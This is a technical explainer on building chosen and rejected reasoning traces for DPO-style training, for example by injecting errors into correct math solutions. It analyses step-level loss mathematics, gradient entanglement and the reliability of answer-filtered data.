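# Process-level preference optimisation for multi-step reasoning: building chosen and rejected traces by injecting errors

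## Reasoning traces, preference pairs and the two kinds of label

Process-level preference optimisation trains large language models to reason in several steps. It uses pairs of worked solutions to the same problem, one preferred and one not, that differ in the quality of their steps, whatever their final answers. Often the worse solution is a correct one with a known mistake inserted. The approach combines direct preference optimisation (DPO), which steers a model towards the responses people prefer, with research on grading a model's reasoning step by step.

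### Traces, steps and two collections of problems

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on all the text before it. On a mathematics problem, models usually write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) call all the steps written after the question, including the one that gives the answer, a reasoning trace. Writing the intermediate steps affects accuracy. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found that a 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of school word problems with intermediate steps, but only 5.2% when trained to give the answer without them.

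A step is one unit of a trace, and papers divide traces differently. Uesato and colleagues treat each line as a step, while *PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024) uses sentences. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) uses symbolic logic, where a step is a set of supporting facts, a rule and a conclusion. Line breaks alone are a poor guide to where steps end. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that some solutions had a break after every fragment while others ran several inferences together, so they had a language model re-divide the solutions before human experts looked for mistakes. The prefix of a step is the question and all the steps before it.

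Much of this research uses the same two problem sets, GSM8K and MATH. GSM8K (Cobbe and colleagues) has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, each with a solution in ordinary language. MATH (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*) has 12,500 high-school competition problems, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, each with a full solution and a boxed final answer that a program can check. Neither is hard for leading models any more. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) dates the first score above 90% on GSM8K to roughly three years after its release, and a nearly perfect score on MATH to December 2024. Gains on either set are now evidence about training methods for small models and provide little evidence about frontier models.

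### One problem and three faulty solutions

The table gives one correct trace and three faulty ones for a problem like those in GSM8K: "A school has 12 boxes of 8 pencils. Fifteen pencils are broken, and 9 children share the rest equally. How many does each child get?"

| Trace | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Final answer | First error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12 × 8 = 96 | 96 − 15 = 81 | 81 / 9 = 9 | 9 (right) | none |
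| Carried error | 12 × 8 = 96 | 96 − 15 = 72 | 72 / 9 = 8 | 8 (wrong) | step 2 |
| Hidden error | 12 × 8 = 96 | 96 − 15 = 72 | 81 / 9 = 9 | 9 (right) | step 2 |
| Skipped step | 12 × 8 = 96 | 96 / 9 = 10⅔ | | 10⅔ (wrong) | step 2 |

In the carried-error trace, the subtraction is wrong but the division is correct, since 72 / 9 is 8. *Faith and Fate* (2023), a study of how models fail at multiplication, logic puzzles and similar tasks, names both kinds of error. The 72 is a local error, a wrong computation on correct inputs. The 8 is a propagation error, a correct computation on a wrong input. The hidden-error trace has the same false subtraction, but its next line starts from 81, which no earlier line produced. Its final 9 is a restoration error, a correct value that does not come from the written computation.

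The arithmetic in the skipped-step trace is correct, but its second line shares out all 96 pencils, which nothing in the problem justifies. A checker that only redid the arithmetic would pass it. This is why Zheng and colleagues told their annotators to count invalid deductions, misread concepts and missing conditions or justifications as errors, as well as miscalculations. Even with such a list, graders could reasonably disagree about some traces. One that went from 96 straight to "81 / 9 = 9" would use the result of the subtraction without showing it, which could be an error or just terse writing.

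The first error of a trace is the earliest step that does not follow from its prefix. Chi and Wang define this exactly for symbolic logic, where a step is prefix-valid if its conclusion can be derived from the initial facts and the preceding steps using a fixed set of rules. They describe a faulty trace by the position of its first error, *k*, and the type of the error, *e*. All steps before *k* must match the correct trace, step *k* must not be prefix-valid, and a program recomputes every step after *k* from the corrupted state. The carried-error trace fits this description, with *k* = 2 and a miscalculation as *e*, and its last line follows from the mistake. The hidden-error trace does not fit, because its last line ignores the 72.

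Researchers single out the first error because it is debatable whether later steps, such as "72 / 9 = 8", count as correct. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators for the first major mistake, then counted that step and all later ones as incorrect. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues supervised their model only up to the first incorrect step. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) has a separate category, the accumulation error, for a step that is valid in itself but has a false premise. These conventions agree about the second line of the carried-error trace but differ over the third.

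### Outcome labels and process labels

An outcome label depends only on a trace's final answer, while a process label depends on whether the steps are valid. In the notation of *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trace of *n* steps has one outcome label and *n* process labels, each 1 if the step is valid given the steps before it and 0 otherwise.

Outcome labels are easy to produce wherever a reference answer exists. For the pencil problem, a program accepts any trace that ends in 9. Process labels require a human expert, a second model or a theorem prover to check each inference. Both kinds of label mark the carried-error and skipped-step traces as failures, and the process labels also show where each error is. The two kinds disagree on the hidden-error trace, whose outcome label is "correct" even though its second step is false. In 2021, Cobbe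 and colleagues labelled training solutions by final answer and noted that some would reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. The opposite case, in which every step is valid but the answer is wrong, is rare. Zheng and colleagues found it in fewer than 1% of solutions, mostly on olympiad problems, and discarded those solutions.

One can remove the disagreement by defining a correct step in terms of the final answer. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) notes that earlier work had no formal definition of a correct step, and supplies one through two axioms: a trace whose steps are all correct has a right answer, and a trace with any incorrect step has a wrong one. This is convenient for proofs, but it means that any step in a trace with a right answer counts as correct, including "96 − 15 = 72" in the hidden-error trace. Judging steps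 by the final answer seems the wrong way round for training a model to reason validly, and prefix-validity is the better definition.

How often the two labels disagree depends on the problems and on the model. Zheng and colleagues had experts inspect solutions from twelve open models of the time. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share with at least one faulty step was 3.5% on GSM8K and 18.8% on MATH, rising to 32.2% and 51.8% on the olympiad-level sets OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. *GRACE* (2026), which tests reasoning over a supplied text, instead reports how many flawed traces ended correctly. Of traces with at least one step unfaithful to the text, 49.5% still reached the right answer. Some models used memorised facts that happened to agree with the expected answer, and others corrected the error later in the trace.

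These numbers do not mean that half of all correct answers are lucky. The simplest kind of hidden error, a wrong value that later becomes right without explanation, was common in the older models tested in *Faith and Fate*. When those models multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size absent from training, 82.3% of correct answers had an error somewhere in the computation. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for the same pattern in newer models and found it only on problems the model had probably seen in training. Current reasoning models write long traces with detours, and their false steps tend to occur in those detours. According to *ReasoningFlow* (2026), most such errors never serve as a premise for the final answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) sorted 24 correct-answer traces that contained a reasoning error. In eight, the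 error was in an exploratory branch or the model repaired it; in seven, it concerned a side claim; and in seven, it was a numerical or algebraic slip that did not affect the conclusion. Only two had a substantive gap in the argument. The sample is tiny, and raters disagreed most about how to code exploratory passages, but the result suggests that a process label that penalises every false sentence will reject many sound arguments.

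### From labels to training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given traces. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, write the objective as the maximisation of

$$\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where *x* is the question, *y*<sub>t</sub> is the token at position *t* of the given trace, *y*<sub><t</sub> is everything before that token, and π<sub>θ</sub> is the model with its adjustable parameters θ. Training on the correct pencil trace makes "81" more probable after "96 − 15 =". No wrong trace appears in the objective, so SFT carries no explicit information about which mistakes to avoid.

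A process reward model (PRM) is a separate model that scores individual steps. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs to predict, after each step, whether the step is correct, and scored a whole solution by multiplying the predicted probabilities of correctness. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reserves the name for models of step correctness but notes that others apply it to models that estimate the chance of eventually reaching a right answer. These two kinds of model can score the hidden error differently. If a model often writes "96 − 15 = 72" and then finishes with 9 anyway, the estimated chance of eventual success can be high even though the subtraction is false.

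DPO needs no separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a more complicated and often unstable procedure. Each training example has three parts: a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Training starts from a model that has usually been through SFT, and a frozen copy of that starting point, the reference model, stays alongside for comparison. The loss is

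$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \text{where} \quad h(y) = \log \dfrac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

*x* is the prompt, *y*<sub>w</sub> the chosen response and *y*<sub>l</sub> the rejected one (w for "win", l for "lose"). π<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training and π<sub>ref</sub> the reference model. The fraction in *h*(*y*) is a response's current probability divided by its probability at the start of training. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β is a positive constant that sets how strongly the comparison counts, and 𝔼 is the average over the training pairs. The loss falls as the chosen response's probability, relative to the reference model, rises more than the rejected one's. The margin is *h*(*y*<sub>w</sub>) − *h*(*y*<sub>l</sub>),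 the difference between the two logarithms before multiplication by β.

If the chosen trace becomes twice as probable as it was and the rejected trace half as probable, the margin is log 2 − log ½, or about 1.39. With β = 0.2, the value Lahlou and colleagues used, the loss for that pair is about 0.56, down from 0.69 at the start, when the margin was zero. The margin can grow even when the chosen trace becomes less probable, because DPO often moves both probabilities in the same direction, as *ChainPrune* (2026) points out.

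Labels determine which trace in a pair is chosen and which is rejected. Outcome labels alone cannot rank the correct pencil trace above the hidden-error trace, because both reach the correct answer. The hidden-error trace may also be chosen over the carried-error trace. Those two share their first two lines, so the pair would train the model to follow "96 − 15 = 72" with "81 / 9 = 9". *Learning Planning-based Reasoning by Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing* (2024) addresses this by adding pairs in which both traces answer correctly and a process score determines which is chosen.

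### Three choices behind every method

Building such pairs requires a source of correct traces. Lahlou and colleagues use the human-written solutions from GSM8K. Another option is to sample solutions from a model and keep those with the right answer, but these can still contain errors in their steps. Chi and Wang use a program to assemble each chain from logical rules and a symbolic prover to check every step. They use their pairs to train process reward models rather than for DPO, but the construction is the same.

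The next decision is where the error comes from. A sampled negative is a faulty trace that a model produced while trying to solve the problem. Error injection deliberately alters a correct trace, for example by replacing its digits at random or by having a language model add a mistake of a given type. Lahlou and colleagues observe that an arbitrary string of tokens would also be invalid, but the model would learn nothing useful from it. They want rejected steps that are almost correct, or that contain errors a person or a model would plausibly make. A rejected trace that closely resembles a correct one, such as one with the step "96 − 15 = 72", is called a hard negative.

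Methods also differ in how much of the trace the loss covers. Ordinary DPO takes the question as the prompt and compares whole solutions, so for the pencil problem the loss covers all three lines of each trace. Step-DPO, as *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes it, moves the correct opening into the prompt and compares only the next step. Given the question and "12 × 8 = 96", it trains the model to prefer "96 − 15 = 81" to "96 − 15 = 72". *Full-Step-DPO* itself compares full solutions but weights their steps by rewards from a process reward model. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) still builds its preference triples at individual steps, and it refreshes the data periodically to keep up with the model as it changes.

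## What the training loss learns from a pair: the mathematics

Step-DPO puts the correct opening of a solution into the prompt, so that training concentrates on the step where two solutions first differ. Ordinary DPO on whole traces has the same focus whenever both traces open with exactly the same text, as a correct trace and its error-injected copy do. Restricting the loss adds no further focus for such pairs because of how they are built.

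### The margin as a sum over steps

A model's probability for a trace is the product of its probabilities for the steps, each given its prefix. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For step *i* of a trace *y*, let

$$\rho_i(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}.$$

This log-ratio is positive if the step has become more probable since training began, and negative if it has become less probable. For a chosen trace of *n*<sub>w</sub> steps and a rejected trace of *n*<sub>l</sub> steps, the margin is

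$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{n_w} \rho_i(y_w) - \sum_{i=1}^{n_l} \rho_i(y_l).$$

The same split works for single tokens. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats β times each token's log-ratio as that token's reward. These rewards are partly a convention, because the loss depends only on their total. Adding 0.3 to one step's reward and subtracting 0.3 from the next would leave the loss unchanged. *Se-DPO* (2026), which weights tokens by such rewards, acknowledges that the split is not unique and uses the log-ratio version because anyone with the two models can reproduce it.

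The gradient of the loss gives the effect of one update:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)\left[\sum_{i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s_i^w \mid x, s_{<i}^w) - \sum_{i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s_i^l \mid x, s_{<i}^l)\right].$$

The gradient weight βσ(−β*M*) is one number for the whole pair. Inside the bracket, every chosen step has a coefficient of +1 and every rejected step has a coefficient of −1, so the faulty step gets the same coefficient as the other rejected steps.

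### A shared opening cancels

Suppose the two traces are identical up to step *k* − 1. Each of those steps then has the same text and the same prefix in both traces, so its two log-ratios are equal whatever the model's parameters, and they cancel:

$$M = \sum_{i=k}^{n_w} \rho_i(y_w) - \sum_{i=k}^{n_l} \rho_i(y_l).$$

Moving the shared steps into the prompt and comparing only what follows gives the same margin. The two losses are the same function of the parameters, so they have the same gradient.

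The correct pencil trace and the carried-error trace share the line "12 × 8 = 96". Suppose β is 0.1 and, after the split, the chosen trace has a total log-ratio of +0.2 and the rejected trace −1.3. The margin is 1.5, and β times the margin is 0.15. The loss is log(1 + e<sup>−0.15</sup>), or about 0.621, and the gradient weight is 0.1 × σ(−0.15), or about 0.046. If the shared line has a log-ratio of −0.4, the whole-trace totals are −0.2 and −1.7, but their difference is still 1.5, so the loss and the gradient weight stay the same.

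At the start of training the gradient weight was 0.05, so it has barely changed. With β at 0.1, the margin must reach about 11 before the weight falls to half its initial value. By then the ratio of the chosen trace's probability to the rejected one's has grown by a factor of about 59,000. DPO therefore keeps pushing a pair apart long after the model gives the correct trace a clearly higher probability.

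In *Step-Controlled DPO*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) apply the loss only to the steps after the split. They argue that ordinary DPO also penalises the correct early steps of a rejected solution, and that their narrower loss avoids this. But their pairs share every step before the split, so the restriction doesn't change the loss on those pairs, and any advantage over ordinary DPO has to come from the pairs themselves.

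The loss does penalise correct steps when solutions are sampled independently. A model might fail the pencil problem by writing "8 × 12 = 96", then "96 − 15 = 72", then "72 / 9 = 8". Its first line is correct, but it differs from "12 × 8 = 96" at the first token, so nothing cancels and the loss makes the line less probable. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) attributes DPO's weak credit assignment to the long correct openings that wrong solutions share with right ones. An opening that matches word for word cancels out of the margin, so the difficulty must lie mainly with openings that agree in content but differ in wording. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* that irrelevant or false steps in a chosen solution also become more probable.

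Over many pairs, some of this noise should average out, since sound steps appear on both sides and errors mostly on one. For example, *From r to Q* (2024) altered a summary to give a higher job title and salary, and the token rewards of a DPO-trained model picked out the altered words. But in a solution where "4 less than a dozen" was written as 4 × (12 − 4), Lu and colleagues found that the rewards of their own model marked the mistake and those of an ordinary DPO model did not. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also found DPO's token rewards imprecise, on a question about sorting five numbers. These few displayed examples show only that whole-trace training sometimes locates an error and sometimes misses it.

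### One step, the rest of the trace, or every step with a weight

A general version of the margin gives each step its own weight, *a*<sub>i</sub> in the chosen trace and *b*<sub>i</sub> in the rejected one:

$$M_{a,b} = \sum_{i} a_i\,\rho_i(y_w) - \sum_{i} b_i\,\rho_i(y_l).$$

The table applies three choices of weights to the correct trace and the carried-error trace.

| Scope of the loss | Weights | Steps pushed up | Steps pushed down |
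|---|---|---|---|
| The differing step | 1 at step *k*, 0 elsewhere | 96 − 15 = 81 | 96 − 15 = 72 |
| Everything after the split | 1 from step *k* onwards | 96 − 15 = 81; 81 / 9 = 9 | 96 − 15 = 72; 72 / 9 = 8 |
| All steps, weighted | Set by a score for each step | The same as above, in proportion to the weights | The same as above, in proportion to the weights |

If the loss weights every step, the shared line "12 × 8 = 96" cancels only when it has the same weight in the chosen and rejected traces. Otherwise, training pushes the line's probability up or down in proportion to the difference between the two weights.

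*Full-Step-DPO* applies its weights to the steps inside the gradient and leaves the factor in front unchanged. If *r*<sub>i</sub> is a process reward model's score for step *i*, the weights are

$$\alpha_i^w = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}}, \qquad \alpha_i^l = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}},$$

where γ sets how sharply the scores matter. High-scoring steps therefore dominate the push up, and low-scoring steps dominate the push down. Suppose γ is 1, correct steps score 0.9, and both the false subtraction and the line after it score 0.1. The shared first line then has a weight of 0.33 in the chosen trace and 0.18 in the rejected one, a net push upwards. This gives the model a reason to keep its correct opening, which the other two scopes lack.

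*Full-Step-DPO* describes the method as equivalent to ordinary DPO when γ approaches 0, which is true, up to a constant factor, if both traces have the same number of steps. Here the chosen trace has three steps and the skipped-step trace has two. With equal weights, the shared first line would count 1/3 on the chosen side and 1/2 on the rejected side, so the update would lower the probability of a correct step. Losses that divide by the length of the trace have the same defect.

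Weights can also apply to single tokens. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) compares the gradient of each rejected token with the gradients of chosen responses, both in the same pair and on average across the dataset. A token whose gradient points the same way as the chosen ones receives a smaller penalty, because pushing it down would also harm the chosen response. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way on about 209,000 general preference pairs scored 0.97 points higher than ordinary DPO on average over 11 benchmarks. The formula keeps every rejected weight between 0.27 and 0.73 and every chosen weight at 1, so it also weakens the penalty overall. On an error-injected pair, it would leave a net upward push on the shared opening.

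### What a coherent continuation adds

After an error is injected, the rejected trace can end at the false step, or the later steps can be recomputed to follow from it. Recomputing produces a complete solution with a wrong answer, much like a failure the model might produce itself. It also prevents the model from telling the traces apart by an abrupt ending or by a later line that contradicts an earlier one.

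A loss over everything after the split also penalises sound reasoning. In the carried-error trace, it pushes down "72 / 9 = 8", even though that step is valid given its prefix. The penalty starts small if the model gives the step a high probability. Dutulescu and colleagues note that the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the model's raw scores for the possible next tokens has size 2(1 − *p*), where *p* is the token's probability. If the model gives "8" a probability of 0.98 after "72 / 9 =", that size is 0.04. For a false "72" with a probability of 0.1, it is 1.8. The penalty on the valid step grows if its probability starts to fall.

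The loss also doesn't determine which text gains the probability that "72 / 9 = 8" loses. The model might become more likely to correct the mistake. It might also become more likely to write "81 / 9 = 9" after "96 − 15 = 72", the hidden error of the earlier example, because the chosen trace raises the probability of that line in a very similar context. Comparing only the differing step avoids this risk, but the pair then provides no information about how a solution should end.

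### Why the correct trace can lose probability

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) observes that pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero satisfies the DPO objective whatever happens to the chosen response's probability. *DPO-Shift* (2025) measured the consequence on held-out pairs, where the average log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell after training.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain this with a first-order approximation. Let *g*<sub>w</sub> and *g*<sub>l</sub> be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, and let *C* be the gradient weight times the step size. One update changes the two log-probabilities by

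$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\right), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_l \approx C\left(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\right).$$

The inner product ⟨*g*<sub>w</sub>, *g*<sub>l</sub>⟩ is large when a parameter change that makes one response more probable does the same for the other. Yuan and colleagues call the resulting dependence gradient entanglement. Suppose the squared lengths of the gradients are 4 for the chosen trace and 9 for the rejected one, and the inner product is 5. The chosen log-probability then falls by *C* and the rejected one by 4*C*. The margin grows by 3*C*, so the loss falls even though the correct trace becomes less probable. In their experiments the rejected gradient was usually longer than the chosen one, which makes this outcome more likely.

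Nearly identical traces tend to have a large inner product. To find where the loss of probability occurs, Yuan and colleagues analyse two responses that differ in a single token. In their simplified model, one update has three effects on the chosen response:

- The tokens before the difference do not change.
- At the difference, the chosen token's log-probability rises in proportion to 1 − *p*<sub>w</sub> + *p*<sub>l</sub>, where *p*<sub>w</sub> and *p*<sub>l</sub> are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens. (The theorem in the main text has the last two terms swapped; the derivation in the appendix gives them correctly.)
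- The tokens after the difference become less probable, provided that the model is surer of them in the chosen context than in the rejected one.

The fall in the last item is easiest to follow with the correct trace and the hidden-error trace, which both end in "81 / 9 = 9". Suppose only two tokens are possible at the start of that line, and the model gives "81" a probability of 0.9 after the correct subtraction and 0.6 after the false one. The chosen half of the pair raises the score of "81" by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the rejected half lowers it by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The simplified model assumes that both changes apply to the same score, so the net effect is −0.3 and "81" becomes less probable even after the correct subtraction. In real networks, similar contexts share parameters only partly.

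Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages. When the two responses were single words, "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen one became more probable. When identical words followed both labels, the chosen response became less probable, and its probability fell more steeply with a longer ending. The measured gradients with these endings still satisfied the theory's condition for the chosen probability to rise. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose. The effect of matching text is therefore better established than the exact condition for it.

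The unfavourable case for injected errors is an early mistake followed by a long stretch of matching text. Stopping after the false step removes that stretch. A coherent continuation also leaves fewer matching tokens, replacing 81 and 9 with 72 and 8, but it helps less.

A long shared opening can also matter, even though it cancels in the margin. An update aimed at the differing token also changes parameters on which the opening depends, which shifts the log-probabilities of both traces by the same amount. In a second simplified model, with traces that differ only in their last token, Yuan and colleagues found that a longer opening makes this shared shift more likely to outweigh the intended change, in which case both probabilities rise or both fall.

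Researchers do not fully agree on why the probability of the chosen response falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) proves that similarity between the model's internal representations of the two responses drives the fall. It rejects the "squeezing effect" that Ren and Sutherland proposed in 2024, in which making an unlikely response even less likely concentrates probability on outputs that were already likely. According to the paper, the chosen response never becomes less probable in the linear setting that Ren and Sutherland studied.

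The fall can be harmless, because a correct solution has many paraphrases and a model could move probability from the training trace to another sound version. But nothing in the loss makes it do so, and *Unintentional Unalignment* warns that almost any shift away from the chosen response is catastrophic when only a few responses are correct. Reasoning problems with one right answer seem closer to that case than open-ended conversation does.

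### Keeping the correct trace probable

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in 2024, after they saw chosen responses lose probability on pairs with few differences. Their loss is the same as DPO's while the chosen trace is at least as probable as it was under the reference model, and it adds a penalty otherwise. If *R*<sub>w</sub> and *R*<sub>l</sub> are the total log-ratios of the two traces, it is, in the form that Yuan and colleagues give,

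$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta R_w - \beta R_l - \lambda \max(0, -R_w)\right),$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the earlier example, with the shared opening included, *R*<sub>w</sub> was −0.2 and *R*<sub>l</sub> was −1.7. With β at 0.1 and λ at 1, the expression in brackets falls from 0.15 to −0.05, and the loss rises from 0.621 to about 0.718. The model can no longer reach a low loss on this pair by reducing both probabilities.

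With this penalty, the scope of the loss matters again, because the total *R*<sub>w</sub> includes the shared opening, which no longer cancels. Moving the opening into the prompt raises *R*<sub>w</sub> to +0.2 and removes the penalty, even though the whole trace is still less probable than before training. Anyone who uses DPO-Positive to protect whole solutions should therefore compute the penalty over the whole chosen trace.

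A simpler remedy adds a likelihood term, −λ log π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub> | *x*), to the DPO loss. This term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen trace, weighted by λ, and it applies whether or not that trace has lost probability. *ChainPrune* compared DPO with this term against plain DPO and SimPO, a variant that has no reference model and divides each trace's log-probability by its length. Adding the term gave much shorter reasoning without loss of quality. The pairs mainly rewarded brevity, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about pairs with injected errors.

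Yuan and colleagues compared several losses on a summarisation dataset. With DPO, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses tended to fall. With DPO-Positive and three losses that had likelihood terms, the chosen log-probability rose consistently. According to their analysis, pushing the chosen response's probability up more strongly makes it harder to lower the rejected one's. If the two traces are nearly the same, the faulty one may become more probable along with the correct one. A likelihood term also reinforces any false step in the chosen trace.

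More selective remedies are meant to avoid this trade-off. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) train models to extract structured records from text, with rejected records that often differ from the correct ones in a single label or link. They add a likelihood term only for correct tokens the model is unsure of. Their method beat the strongest DPO variants in every comparison on SciERC, a dataset of annotated scientific text. Yuan and colleagues suggest dividing each gradient by its own length. To first order, this guarantees that the chosen response's likelihood does not fall and the rejected one's does not rise, because the inner product of two gradients cannot exceed the product of their lengths.

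### Single steps and reinforcement learning

Setlur and colleagues give a theoretical reason to contrast single steps after a shared prefix. They start from the chance that a model reaches the right answer if it continues from a given step. The advantage of a step is the change in that chance when the model adds the step. Their theorem states that DPO on suitable pairs has the same optimum as advantage-weighted reinforcement learning, which imitates a model's own steps but gives greater weight to those with a higher advantage. At that optimum,

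$$\pi(s \mid x, s_{<i}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{SFT}}(s \mid x, s_{<i})\, \exp\left(\frac{A(x, s_{<i}; s)}{\beta}\right),$$

where π<sub>SFT</sub> is the fine-tuned model from which training starts and *A* is the advantage. Suppose that after "12 × 8 = 96" the model writes "96 − 15 = 81" with probability 0.8 and "96 − 15 = 72" with probability 0.2. It then reaches the right answer 95% of the time from the first line and 5% from the second. The advantages differ by 0.9. With β at 0.5, the odds of the correct line grow by a factor of e<sup>1.8</sup>, or about 6, and its probability rises to 0.96.

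The theorem assumes that the starting model generates both the shared prefix and the two candidate next steps. *GPO* (2025) states the same conditions for its version of the result. The theorem also assumes that the steps' advantages determine how often each step wins. In the proof, one step beats another with probability σ(*A*<sub>1</sub> − *A*<sub>2</sub>), where *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub> are their advantages. Two advantages at the same prefix differ by at most 1, so even the best possible step beats the worst possible one only 73% of the time.

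Pairs with injected errors do not meet these conditions. If the prefix comes from a human-written solution, the model did not generate it, and if the error is a random change of digits, the model might never write that step. When a model edits errors into its own correct solutions, the idea behind *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (2024), the prefix can be right, but the mistakes do not have the right distribution. The pairs of Lu and colleagues come closer to meeting the conditions because the same model continues its own prefix. However, it does so at a raised sampling temperature, which makes its choices more random.

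The sampling condition matters mainly in practice, because with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, DPO would recover the same advantages from any set of pairs that covered all the relevant steps. Error injection departs from the theorem more seriously in its labels. The correct step is always preferred, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and has no finite optimum. The labels also reflect validity, whereas an advantage reflects the chance of success, which can stay high after a false step. This difference is useful for teaching valid steps, but it means that the theorem cannot justify error injection.

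Setlur and colleagues' main experiment also departs from the theorem. For each problem, they sampled eight wrong solutions and estimated the chance of success after every step. They cut each solution off after the step with the lowest chance and paired it with a complete correct solution. The two traces need not share an opening, so correct early steps could still end up on the rejected side. Even so, the method worked well on GSM8K and MATH with two 7-billion-parameter models. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions matched ordinary supervised fine-tuning on about twice as much synthetic data, and adding training on wrong solutions raised this to about eight times. Ordinary DPO with arbitrary pairs did not improve on supervised fine-tuning, even with β tuned. The result supports cutting a wrong solution off at its decisive mistake, but the experiment did not test whether sharing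 an exact prefix helps.

A smaller experiment followed the theorem more closely. The model had to find a path through a star-shaped graph, where the first node after the centre determines whether the path can succeed, and the researchers re-estimated advantages during training. The method sharply reduced test errors when it started from a lightly trained model or one stopped at its best validation score. It gave no improvement over further supervised fine-tuning when the starting model had memorised its training problems, because almost every step appeared to lead to success. *CPL* (2024), which uses estimated advantages directly in a step-level DPO loss, also depends on how informative those estimates are. An injected error keeps its label however often the model solves the problem, so memorisation would not remove the signal in this way. However, the label would have little effect on the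 model's own solutions if the model never makes that mistake.

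## How correct traces are made, and how often they are correct

Error injection labels a trace as faulty because it departs from an original that is assumed to be correct. If the original contains a mistake before the injected error, both traces share that mistake and it cancels out of the margin, so DPO does not discourage it. DPO tends to reinforce a mistake that comes after the injection point, because it is part of the chosen trace.

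Chosen traces come from four main sources, with different checks behind them.

| Source | What the check covers | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People write the solution | Whatever the writer and reviewers noticed | Slips and omitted steps |
| A model writes it and the answer matches | The final answer | Any step |
| A program fills in a template | The template | A template error, repeated in every problem made from it |
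| A prover or code execution checks it | Each formal step or calculation | The match between the formal version and the problem |

### Human-written and answer-filtered solutions

Human-written solutions, such as those that come with GSM8K and MATH, are in fixed supply, and every new problem needs a new writer.

Answer filtering takes less work. A fine-tuned model writes several solutions to each training problem, and a program keeps those whose final answer matches the reference. Lu and colleagues sampled up to 100 solutions per problem, stopping once they had at least one right and one wrong answer. They also dropped solutions containing words such as "error" or "apologies", which suggest that the model had made a mistake and corrected itself. This produced about 6,500 pairs from each of the two datasets.

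They checked the steps in 87 solutions with correct answers and found errors in two of the 369 steps, or about 0.5%. A chosen trace needs every step to be right, so the error rate per solution matters more. One or two of the 87 solutions were faulty, at most 2.3%, but with a sample this small, the true rate could be as high as about 8%. In most of their data, the model wrote code for its calculations and a computer ran it, which should prevent many arithmetic slips.

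More of the traces that pass the filter are flawed when the problem is hard. Suppose a model solves an easy problem soundly in 40% of attempts and reaches the right answer by luck in 1%. About 2% of the solutions that pass are lucky. If it solves a hard problem soundly in only 1% of attempts and is lucky in another 1%, half of the solutions that pass are lucky. The hard problem yields at least one right answer only 8% of the time with four attempts, but 87% of the time with 100. Heavy sampling therefore adds hard problems to the dataset, and the filter is least reliable on those.

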